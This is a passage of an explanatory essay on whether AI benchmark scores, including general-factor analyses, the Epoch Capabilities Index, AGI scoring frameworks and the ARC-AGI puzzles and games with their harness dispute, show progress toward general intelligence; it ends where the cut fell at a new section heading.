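Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could cause human extinction, makes the narrower argument that the methods behind the proof should work for anything that can be definitively tested, including making AI better at building AI. He adds that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign, so nobody can say that AI just happened to find a famous problem that was easy for it. People had also named chess in advance, but Claude's methods are far more general than Deep Blue's. Yudkowsky's argument applies only to the parts of AI research that have a clear test, and the choice of research directions does not have one.

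Understanding AI describes a possible world in which models solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is compatible with that world. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the proof to Move 37, a brilliant and unexpected move that AlphaGo made against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's creativity was real but confined to Go, so the comparison supports caution about inferring general ability from the proof.

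Forecasters have reacted very differently. Within about a week, betting markets went from a 5% chance to an over 50% chance that someone will resolve P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028. Zvi considers this an overreaction. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% amid the month's scientific results, according to Inc. Russia. If he was responding only to those results, he treated them as about 1.9 times as likely to occur if AGI arrives by 2028 than if it doesn't.

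The surprise alone doesn't justify a large change in someone's estimate of whether AGI is near. Suppose they would have given a proof in 2026 a 2% chance if AGI is near and a 1% chance if it is far. The proof would astonish them either way, but it should raise their probability that AGI is near only from 50% to 67%. If they would have given the proof a 10% chance with AGI near, that probability should rise to 91%. To justify the larger increase, they would need a reason to think that progress in mathematics carries over to work that no program can check.

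## Whether many scores can be combined into one measure of general ability

An AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be better evidence that AGI is near if the ability behind it also helped with other kinds of work. One way to look for such an ability is to check whether models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Psychologists have done this with people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated. He suggested that one underlying ability, general intelligence or *g*, explained the correlation.

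### How to extract a general factor

The analysis starts from a table with one row per model and one column per test. Researchers standardise each column, so that every test has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and then calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. Suppose that scores in mathematics and physics correlate at 0.7, and that each correlates at 0.3 with scores in programming:

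$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.7 & 0.3 \\ 0.7 & 1 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The next step is to find the weighted sum of the three scores that spreads the models out as much as possible, given that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. The best weights here are in the ratio 3 : 3 : 2. Multiplying them by the matrix returns the same weights, 1.9 times as large:

$$R\begin{pmatrix}3\\3\\2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}5.7\\5.7\\3.8\end{pmatrix} = 1.9\begin{pmatrix}3\\3\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

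The multiplier, 1.9, is called an eigenvalue and equals the variance of the weighted sum. Three standardised tests have a total variance of 3, so the weighted sum accounts for 1.9/3, or 63%, of the total. This sum is the first principal component, which many studies use as the general factor. The second eigenvalue is 0.8, and its component mainly separates models that are better at programming from models that are better at the other two subjects. Factor analysis is a closely related method designed to exclude variation specific to a single test.

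The 63% is less impressive than it sounds, because even three unrelated tests would give 33%. And whenever all the correlations are positive, the first component has positive weights on every test, so researchers can always find a component to call general ability. They therefore often use Horn's parallel analysis. They shuffle each column many times to destroy the correlations, and keep a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than at least 95% of those from the shuffled tables.

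*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that in people, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in test scores. It also predicts how well people do at school and at work. But psychologists still disagree about what it is. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests could correlate just because they draw on some of the same skills. If each test draws on a random 60% of a large pool of small, independent skills, any two tests will correlate at about 0.6. The first component would then be a useful summary of this overlap, but nothing in the brain would correspond to it.

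### Other reasons why models' scores rise together

Among children aged two to twelve, shoe size and vocabulary would correlate strongly, because both grow with age. Release date has a similar effect on AI models' scores, since later models tend to be better at everything. In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, and 72% on GPQA Diamond. Even if nothing else connected these two tests, their scores would correlate at about √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58.

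Model size matters too. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between twelve tests across 591 models, and that their general factor correlated at about 0.6 with a model's number of parameters. Models also learn from much the same internet text, so they may share the same knowledge and gaps.

The improvement can still be real. A larger model with better training data may well be more capable at everything. But the correlation can't show whether one ability improved or developers improved many abilities separately.

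Krakauer tried to remove the effect of release date. He collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores were missing, and only 19 models had results on all five of his main benchmarks. On those five, the first component, or general factor, accounted for 90% of the variance. After he subtracted each benchmark's trend over time, it still accounted for 77%, and every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively. So in this small sample, release date explains only a modest part of the general factor.

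The "fall" in his title is the decline over time in the share of variance explained by the first component. On the five benchmarks, that share was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77% among those from the following six months. Among models released after that, when reasoning models arrived, it fell to 64% on a set of four benchmarks. Krakauer thinks AI systems have begun to specialise and are moving away from a single general ability.

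The evidence for this is thin. The 64% comes from four models, which he acknowledges is too few for a significance test, and the groups behind the 92% and the 77% had seven models each. Some benchmarks were also nearing saturation. When every model scores near the top, much of the remaining difference between them is noise, which lowers correlations. In every group large enough to test, parallel analysis supported only one factor.

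Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores and found that 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He sees this as a sign that models get better at some tasks at the expense of others, but the subtraction produces negative correlations by itself. His five tests have almost equal weights, so what remains of a model's five scores must add up to roughly zero, and if one remainder is high, the others must be lower on average. This alone gives an average correlation of about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. More interestingly, competition mathematics still correlated positively with GPQA Diamond, and school arithmetic with a programming test, which hints at two narrower abilities beneath the general one.

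### One ability or several

Louis Zhu used more recent data, from a public leaderboard in July 2026. He kept 421 rows, each for one model at one reasoning setting, and 96 of them had scores on all twelve benchmarks. He calls four of the benchmarks economic because they imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps and tools. He tested whether these four measure something that academic tests miss, and he fixed his hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis.

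The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the tests' shared variance. Adjusting for release date reduced this to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so the true effect could be zero or about twice the estimate. With only one row per model, the drop was 24.1 points. Zhu and Krakauer agree that a strong factor remains after the adjustment, but neither has enough data to determine how much of it release date explains.

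The economic benchmarks didn't form a factor of their own. Zhu hid each of them in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was statistically significant with the methods that predicted best, but the simple average did better with methods based on decision trees. Three factors also predicted most of the academic benchmarks better than the average did, so the extra information isn't specific to economic work.

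This supports the breadth argument fairly well, because a model's average on the other tests is a good predictor of its score on a test that resembles office work. Academic scores alone might predict that score less well, though, because Zhu's eleven predictors included the other three economic benchmarks.

#### Do the labels mean anything?

If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysing 48 of them. Among the capability benchmarks, tests with different labels often agreed as closely as tests with the same label, except for summarisation. Assuming one shared ability also predicted answers to individual questions nearly as well as assuming a separate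 ability for each benchmark.

The researchers looked at benchmarks labeled as tests of reasoning, comprehension or refusal, which is whether a model declines harmful requests. Sharing a score format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a label, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. Benchmarks graded by another language model were especially alike. Some of the correlation between benchmarks may therefore come from their score format.

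One example is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must decide which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because of a stereotype, or because it reasons poorly. Models' rankings on BBQ agreed more with their rankings on reasoning tests than with their rankings on other tests of bias.

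A company that announces progress in reasoning, knowledge and comprehension may therefore be reporting the same progress three times. The three could still be separate abilities, though. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and such large differences in size could hide smaller differences between abilities. Desai and colleagues point out that they didn't remove the dominant dimension before comparing labels.

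Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in 2025 and found that only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that they measure what they claim to, according to Zhu. Only 16.0% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. Branford and Kraft (2026) report in *The Benchmark Trap* that more than half relied on a contested definition of what they measure, or on none at all. A test without evidence of validity may still be valid. But combining many tests cancels out only the errors that differ between them, so if they all favour short questions with one right answer, the average will too.

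### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because benchmarks saturate so quickly, models from different years have often taken few of the same tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts them on a common scale anyway. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks and works out their relative difficulty from models that have taken more than one of them. Each model gets a capability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$, and an S-shaped curve connects them:

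$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

Here $a$ is how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose $a$ is 0.1 for two benchmarks, an old one and a new one. One model takes both and scores 88% on the old one and 50% on the new one. By the formula, its capability is 20 points above the old benchmark's difficulty and equal to the new one's, so the new benchmark is 20 points harder. If an early model scored 50% on the old benchmark and a recent model scores 88% on the new one, the recent model is 40 points ahead, even though the two never took the same test. In Epoch AI's actual data, GPT-5 mini at its medium setting is at about 142 on the index, and it scored 78% on a mock mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath.

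This works well if all the benchmarks measure roughly the same ability. If the new benchmark also tests something else, the 20 points reflect both its extra difficulty and the different kind of task. A single number per model also can't represent opposite strengths. Most people find the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI easy and do little better than guess on GPQA, whereas many models have done well on GPQA and poorly on ARC-AGI.

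In the example, a 20-point gain raises a model's score from 12% to 50% on one benchmark, or from 50% to 88% on an easier one. The index's faster growth since April 2024 therefore means that models are getting through successive benchmarks sooner. This trend is a good basis for predicting next year's scores on similar tests. It is weaker evidence of general ability, because scores would also rise this way if companies improved a dozen separate skills at once. The index also has no level that counts as AGI, so its trend can't show how far models are from AGI.

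### Scores that state a distance to AGI

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They score an AI on ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of research on human test scores. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI.

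| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more, but neither model scored anything on long-term memory storage, which accounts for 10 of the 43 points GPT-5 still lacks. At the overall pace, gaining those 43 points would take another 42 months, until early 2029. That projection assumes progress on memory storage, where the trend between the two models is flat and so gives no date.

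In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He and Laura Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps. They think long-term memory storage needs a breakthrough, though one no bigger than the first reasoning models. The 95% threshold is well chosen because a system that scores zero on any ability can't score above 90% overall.

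Because the list of abilities is fixed, nobody can drop an inconvenient one after seeing the results. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the score measures breadth across domains, but not autonomy or transfer to new conditions. A system could therefore score 100% and still fall short of OpenAI's definition of AGI.

The list of ten abilities also comes from correlations found in people, and machine abilities may divide differently. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac found a general factor across their 591 models but couldn't interpret the four narrower factors beneath it. The list is still a sensible checklist of what to test.

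*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes scoring AI systems separately on ten faculties instead of giving them a single total. The faculties are perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. AI systems and a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school would take the same private tests under the same conditions. Each system's profile would show what percentage of people it beats on each faculty.

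They say a system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real-world settings, while one with a serious weakness in any of them would probably fail at some things most people can do. Few people would meet the first standard. If scores on the faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all of them. If scores were normally distributed and every pair correlated at 0.5, one in eleven would be. A system could therefore miss this standard and still be as well-rounded as most people.

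The framework is still a plan, and the profiles that Burnell and colleagues show are hypothetical. They also say that good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Sceptics think AI lacks some of these abilities, so a profile based on existing benchmarks would be least reliable for the most disputed abilities.

### What an average assumes

Suppose a system scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth. The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by ten, which gives 90%. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root, which gives 0%. The minimum is also 0%:

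$$\frac{9 \times 1 + 0}{10} = 0.9, \qquad \left(1^9 \times 0\right)^{1/10} = 0, \qquad \min(1, \dots, 1, 0) = 0$$

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares these measures and the harmonic mean by how much each lets strong abilities make up for weak ones. The table shows how the four measures change as the weakest ability improves while the other nine stay at 100%.

| Weakest ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
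|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 63% | 9% | 1% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% | 50% |

With the arithmetic mean, a ten-point gain on one ability makes up for a ten-point loss on any other. With the geometric mean, doubling one score makes up for halving another, but a zero on any ability makes the mean zero. The harmonic mean penalises low scores even more heavily. If the minimum is used, gains on other abilities can't make up for the lowest score.

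The geometric mean is too sensitive to scores near zero. It can jump from 0% to 63% when the weakest score rises from 0% to 1%, so one lucky answer on one test could greatly change the result. Both the geometric mean and the minimum would also give GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same score of 0%, hiding a large improvement.

The best measure depends on how many abilities a typical task needs. Suppose each task needs $k$ of the ten abilities, every combination is equally common, and the system fails only the tasks that need the one ability it lacks. It can then do a share $1 - k/10$ of all tasks, which is 90% if each task needs one ability, 50% if each needs five, and 0% if each needs all ten. The arithmetic mean of the ability scores gives the correct share in the first case, and the minimum does in the last.

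A benchmark question may need only two or three abilities, whereas a job that lasts for months probably needs nearly all of them, including long-term memory. This is a good reason to worry more about GPT-5's zero on long-term memory than its total score would suggest. Khoja and Hiscott say that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link, which is hard to reconcile with adding up the scores. However, tools can partly replace a missing ability, as written notes do for memory, so a system that scores zero on an ability may still succeed at some tasks that use it.

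In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring performance across a broad range of tasks instead of measuring abilities, without assuming that a single intelligence explains that performance. They warn that two systems with the same average score can be very different, because one may fail only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. Someone must still decide which tasks to include and how much each counts.

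### From a total to a new task

Even a well-designed total score covers only the tasks and conditions in its tests. Reynolds uses the term "projectibility" for whether the evidence supports extending a result to particular untested cases. He separates this from whether the scores share a common scale and whether strength in one area may offset weakness in another. A total could meet both of those conditions and still provide little evidence about performance on a new kind of task.

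He illustrates the problem with an invented legal example. In one study, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it has all the relevant documents. In another, lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in drafts from an application that searches for its own sources. But if the application overlooks a decisive case in 20% of its searches, and the lawyers don't search again, a fifth of the final memos will be seriously wrong. Neither study could have revealed this problem, because the first didn't involve searching and the second counted only false citations.

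Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. When researchers tested two of the leading tools, each gave made-up information in more than 17% of its answers.

The same difficulty arises in inferring general ability from many benchmarks. A generally capable system would be expected to do well in law, mathematics, programming and spatial reasoning, but so would a system that needs short tasks, familiar formats and complete information. Reynolds argues that adding a fifth or a tenth subject won't distinguish between the two if the new tests share those features. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the features and see whether the scores stay high.

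## Whether the ARC-AGI tests measure learning on unfamiliar problems

Reynolds advises changing the features that benchmarks share and seeing whether the scores stay high. François Chollet tried something similar in 2019 with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples, so knowledge from training should help very little. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since released two harder versions. The best AI systems now score close to the maximum on all three, which may be because they have become better at learning or just because they have had a lot of practice.

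### What the puzzles leave out

A puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids and one more grid, which the solver has to transform in the same way. Here is an invented example, much smaller than a real puzzle, with 0 for black and other digits for colours:

$$\text{Example 1:}\quad \begin{pmatrix}2&0&0\\0&3&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix} \to \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\2&3&0\end{pmatrix}$$

$$\text{Example 2:}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0&4&0\\0&0&0\\0&4&0\end{pmatrix} \to \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&4&0\\0&4&0\end{pmatrix}$$

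The first example suggests that coloured cells move to the bottom row. In the second, two of them share a column and one comes to rest on the other, so the rule must be that cells fall until something stops them. Applying this to a new grid gives:

$$\text{Test:}\quad \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&2\\1&0&0\end{pmatrix} \to \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&0&0\\1&0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Solving this puzzle takes some idea of objects and how they fall, but no words, facts or formulas. Chollet limited the required knowledge to "core knowledge", the early abilities to represent objects, number, space and agents that some psychologists think are innate. Real grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and people take about 30 seconds per puzzle, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC Prize keeps the puzzles used for official scoring private so that nobody can memorise the answers.

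For years, ARC-AGI was hard for AI models, as intended. OpenAI's models went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024 (Chollet, quoted in Willison, 2024). That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet said o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model could. However, OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles.

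A very narrow system can also do well. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that trained only on ARC's coloured-grid puzzles. It solved about 76% of a public set of puzzles, and training and testing together took a little over four hours on one chip. This result shows that a high score on version 1 doesn't require general ability, though it doesn't show that o3 was equally narrow.

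### From puzzles to games

Version 2 came out in March 2025. It kept the grids but made the solver combine several rules or apply them in sequence. People needed about five minutes per puzzle. ARC Prize tested the puzzles on more than 400 people and kept only the puzzles that at least two people had solved. In May 2025, o3 scored 3% at its medium setting, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) treats scores below 5% as noise.

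A forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, presented the score as conclusive evidence against the economist Tyler Cowen's claim that o3 was AGI. That conclusion was fair, but the low score didn't mean that AI systems would keep doing poorly on the test. By December 2025 a system from Poetiq had reached 54%, according to ARC Prize (2025), and in July 2026 GPT-5.6 reached 92.5%.

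ARC Prize thinks AI companies trained on puzzles much like its own, whether or not they meant to. A company can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, almost any new puzzle will resemble one the model has trained on. As evidence, ARC Prize notes that Google's Gemini 3 used the right ARC colour for each number in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colour code. So the model had seen ARC material, but how much that raised its score is unknown.

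Version 3, from March 2026, consists of games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell, depending on the game. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says there are "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". The player has to find out what each key does, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to win. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't matter. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

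ARC Prize has made 25 games public and keeps two sets of 55 hidden, one for testing commercial models and one for its own competition. The hidden sets are harder than the public one and mostly work differently, so practice on the public games should help less with them.

ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game without instructions, and kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. It says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this figure results from how it selected the games, and a typical person would score lower.

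### How version 3 scores a level

The score depends on how many moves a player needs. The human baseline $h$ is roughly the median number of moves among the people who completed the level. If an AI system completes it in $a$ moves, its score for the level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Suppose the baseline is 20 moves. A system that takes 25 scores (20/25)², or 64%, and one that takes 40 scores only 25%. Squaring the ratio makes wasted moves expensive, so trying things at random doesn't pay. The 1.15 limits the reward for finding a trick that finishes a level in two moves. (The paper's text puts the maximum for a level at 115%, but its formula squares the limit too, which gives 132%.)

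Later levels count for more of a game's score. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15, so a score of 64% on the third level adds 12.8 percentage points to the score for the game. A system that completes only the first three levels can't score more than 40% on that game, however efficiently it plays. The final score is the average over all games.

ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times as many moves as a human on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible because the system could score at most 4% on that level by then. But levels come in order, so a system that explores slowly before it understands the game would also miss the later levels, which count the most.

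The tests compare AI systems with people who succeeded. Anyone who gave up scores zero on the levels they didn't reach. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. By that estimate, an AI score of 40% is much closer to average human performance than the comparison with successful players suggests.

The version 3 score counts only moves, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that a system can think for as long as it likes between them without penalty. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $20 a game. The score also leaves out everything a system learned in training, although Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills is supposed to take it into account. Version 3 therefore measures how efficiently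 a finished system learns a new game, but not how efficiently it acquired that ability.

### The scores

When version 3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on it. The table shows a few later models' scores on all three versions, taken mostly from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Date | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium) | May 2025 | 53.0% | 3.0% | – |
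| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 2026 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.0% |

ARC-AGI-1 took more than five years to saturate, and ARC-AGI-3 took about six months. But the rows may not be comparable, because ARC Prize's list doesn't include the harness each model used. GPT-6 has two scores here because its results differed by 37 points between harnesses.

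### The harness dispute

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI's researchers blame much of the low score on the official harness. After every move, the harness deleted the private reasoning that the model writes before it answers, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes. Once this record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part, so the model also lost its early moves.

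OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning from one move to the next and summarised long conversations instead of losing the beginning, which is called compaction. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model no longer had to work out the game afresh at every move, and it wrote only a sixth as much text.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison is unfair to Opus 5, which earned its score on the harder hidden games without the two settings. If the settings had also tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the hidden games, that score would have been about 23%.

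In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the hidden games with two harnesses and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which let it carry forward whatever notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with the other, which preserved its reasoning and used compaction. With the standard harness, its score depended heavily on how long it thought, rising from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the other, it scored at least 98% at all four effort levels from medium to maximum. Extra thinking seems to have partly made up for the memory lost with the standard harness.

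#### Does the memory belong to the system?

A score earned by a model that keeps its reasoning between moves should arguably count, because a person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also do badly at these games, even if she could learn. OpenAI adds that its models train with this kind of memory and customers use them with it, so a test that removes it measures the models in a setup that customers don't use.

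ARC Prize had good reasons to use a plain harness. A common setup makes it easier to compare companies' models. Also, people who write a harness can put their own understanding of the games into it, and the score then partly measures their intelligence. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around a few public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game, but on another it scored 0% with or without the harness.

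In a conciliatory reply to OpenAI, Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use, but not harnesses made for the test. He grants that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair, but considers this acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost.

That distinction seems right, because letting a system keep its own reasoning gives it no information about the games, and the same feature is useful for any long task. The 99.9% score is therefore the better measure of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. The 62.7% score is still informative, because Astra could take notes and evidently failed to write down some of what it would need. A game is short enough for a system to keep most of its reasoning, but in a job that lasts for months it would have to rely much more on its own summaries.

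Claims from companies that sell harnesses deserve less weight. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5, and Agno's *ARC-AGI-Arcade* lists several runs above 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Agno's runs cover 183 levels, the size of the public set according to *Schema* (2026). ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves, so high scores on those games are poor evidence of learning.

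Memory may not have been the only obstacle. Models usually receive each frame as 4,096 numbers, whereas people see a picture. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, rather than planning, limits scores on version 3. ARC Prize disagrees because Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game using the same numbers once it had the right strategy, but one game isn't enough to settle the question. If perception was a large part of the problem, some of the later gains came from reading grids better rather than learning faster.

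### The rules behind the right answers

A score doesn't measure how a system found the answer. In Melanie Mitchell's ConceptARC study, models that produced the correct grid stated the intended rule only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people.

Of the other 30%, some rules did not fit the examples. On the puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, for instance, o3 stated a wrong rule and got the right grid by luck. The rest fitted the examples but missed the idea the puzzle was about, usually because they relied on details such as individual colours or the numbers that stand for them. A model that relies on such details may fail when they change.

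*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* reports that a model's stated rule almost always matched the grid it produced, even when both were wrong. This is decent evidence that the rules reflect how the models solved the puzzles, although models might give inaccurate reasons for what they do, as people often do.

The study tested o3 and the Claude and Gemini models of its time, but not the models that now score near 100% on version 3, so the 70% may be badly out of date. The check is well worth repeating on these newer models, especially because ARC Prize says it saw something similar in their transcripts. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 translated some games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections. Astra wrote out how games worked as logical rules and invented its own shorthand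 to keep track of them. A system that does this is probably working the game out rather than recalling an answer.

### What the fast gains show

Before the large gains, Chollet said that any rapid improvement on version 3 would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Lukas Donkers, one of the game developers, was more cautious in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*. He said that near-perfect scores on version 3 wouldn't mean AGI had arrived, though it can't have arrived while version 3 remains unsolved. ARC Prize likewise said in September that it wasn't claiming Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and these games require only a few of those skills.

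Astra used fewer moves than the median tester on 96% of the levels in the hidden games, which it had presumably never seen. This is the best evidence for a wider ability, because Astra couldn't have done it by memorising solutions. Practice on similar games could still have helped a great deal, since the format has been public since March and a company can generate as many similar games as it wants. ARC Prize tries to discount systems that somebody has prepared for its test, but it can't inspect a company's training data.

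The scores in the table may reflect something more specific than general ability. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score nearly the same on the first two versions, but 72.4% and 2.6% on the third. That gap would be odd if all three scores reflected a single ability to learn new things. It could come from practice on games, broader training on long tasks, or the harness.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Someone who plays a hundred different puzzle games gets better at the next one, partly because they have become more skilled at exploring and testing guesses. The importance of this skill for AGI depends on how far it extends beyond puzzle games.

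Four kinds of observation would help to find out:

- **Altered games.** ARC Prize could change the colours, the controls or the shape of the grid in ways that wouldn't bother a person. A large drop in scores would suggest that models had learned the format.
- **Training with and without games.** A company could train two otherwise identical models and give only one of them ARC-like games. If both improved on version 3, practice on the format wouldn't be the explanation. Only the companies can run this experiment, and they have little reason to publish it.
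- **Other unfamiliar tasks.** GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. That is encouraging, although the model could have read about the first *Slay the Spire*. Against this, Epoch AI found that models improved little or not at all when they played a long board game repeatedly.
- **First scores on a new format.** Nobody can have practised for a test that doesn't exist yet.

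Models that had largely mastered the grids in version 1 of ARC-AGI initially scored below 1% on the games in version 3. OpenAI's experiment indicates that these low scores were partly due to lost memory, which makes them weaker evidence than they first seemed that the models had learned a format. Lost memory doesn't fully explain the scores, since GPT-5.6 Sol still got only 38.3% on the easier public games with its memory restored.

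GPT-6.2 has a perfect score on version 3, but Zvi says in *AI #197* that it has the intelligence but "took steps back on many forms of usefulness", and he mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5 instead. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that a good assistant needs more than skill at learning small games.

Version 4 will be the next chance to see models' first scores on a new test. ARC Prize was already working on it when version 3 came out, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026). Its subject is open-ended innovation, according to Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. ARC Prize's list of results for late November 2026 still includes only three versions. If today's best models, with their memory intact, do well on version 4 as soon as it appears, that would be much better evidence of general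 learning than another 100% on version 3. If they start near zero and reach 90% within six months, the same argument about practice will begin again.

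## Whether scores predict unsupervised work

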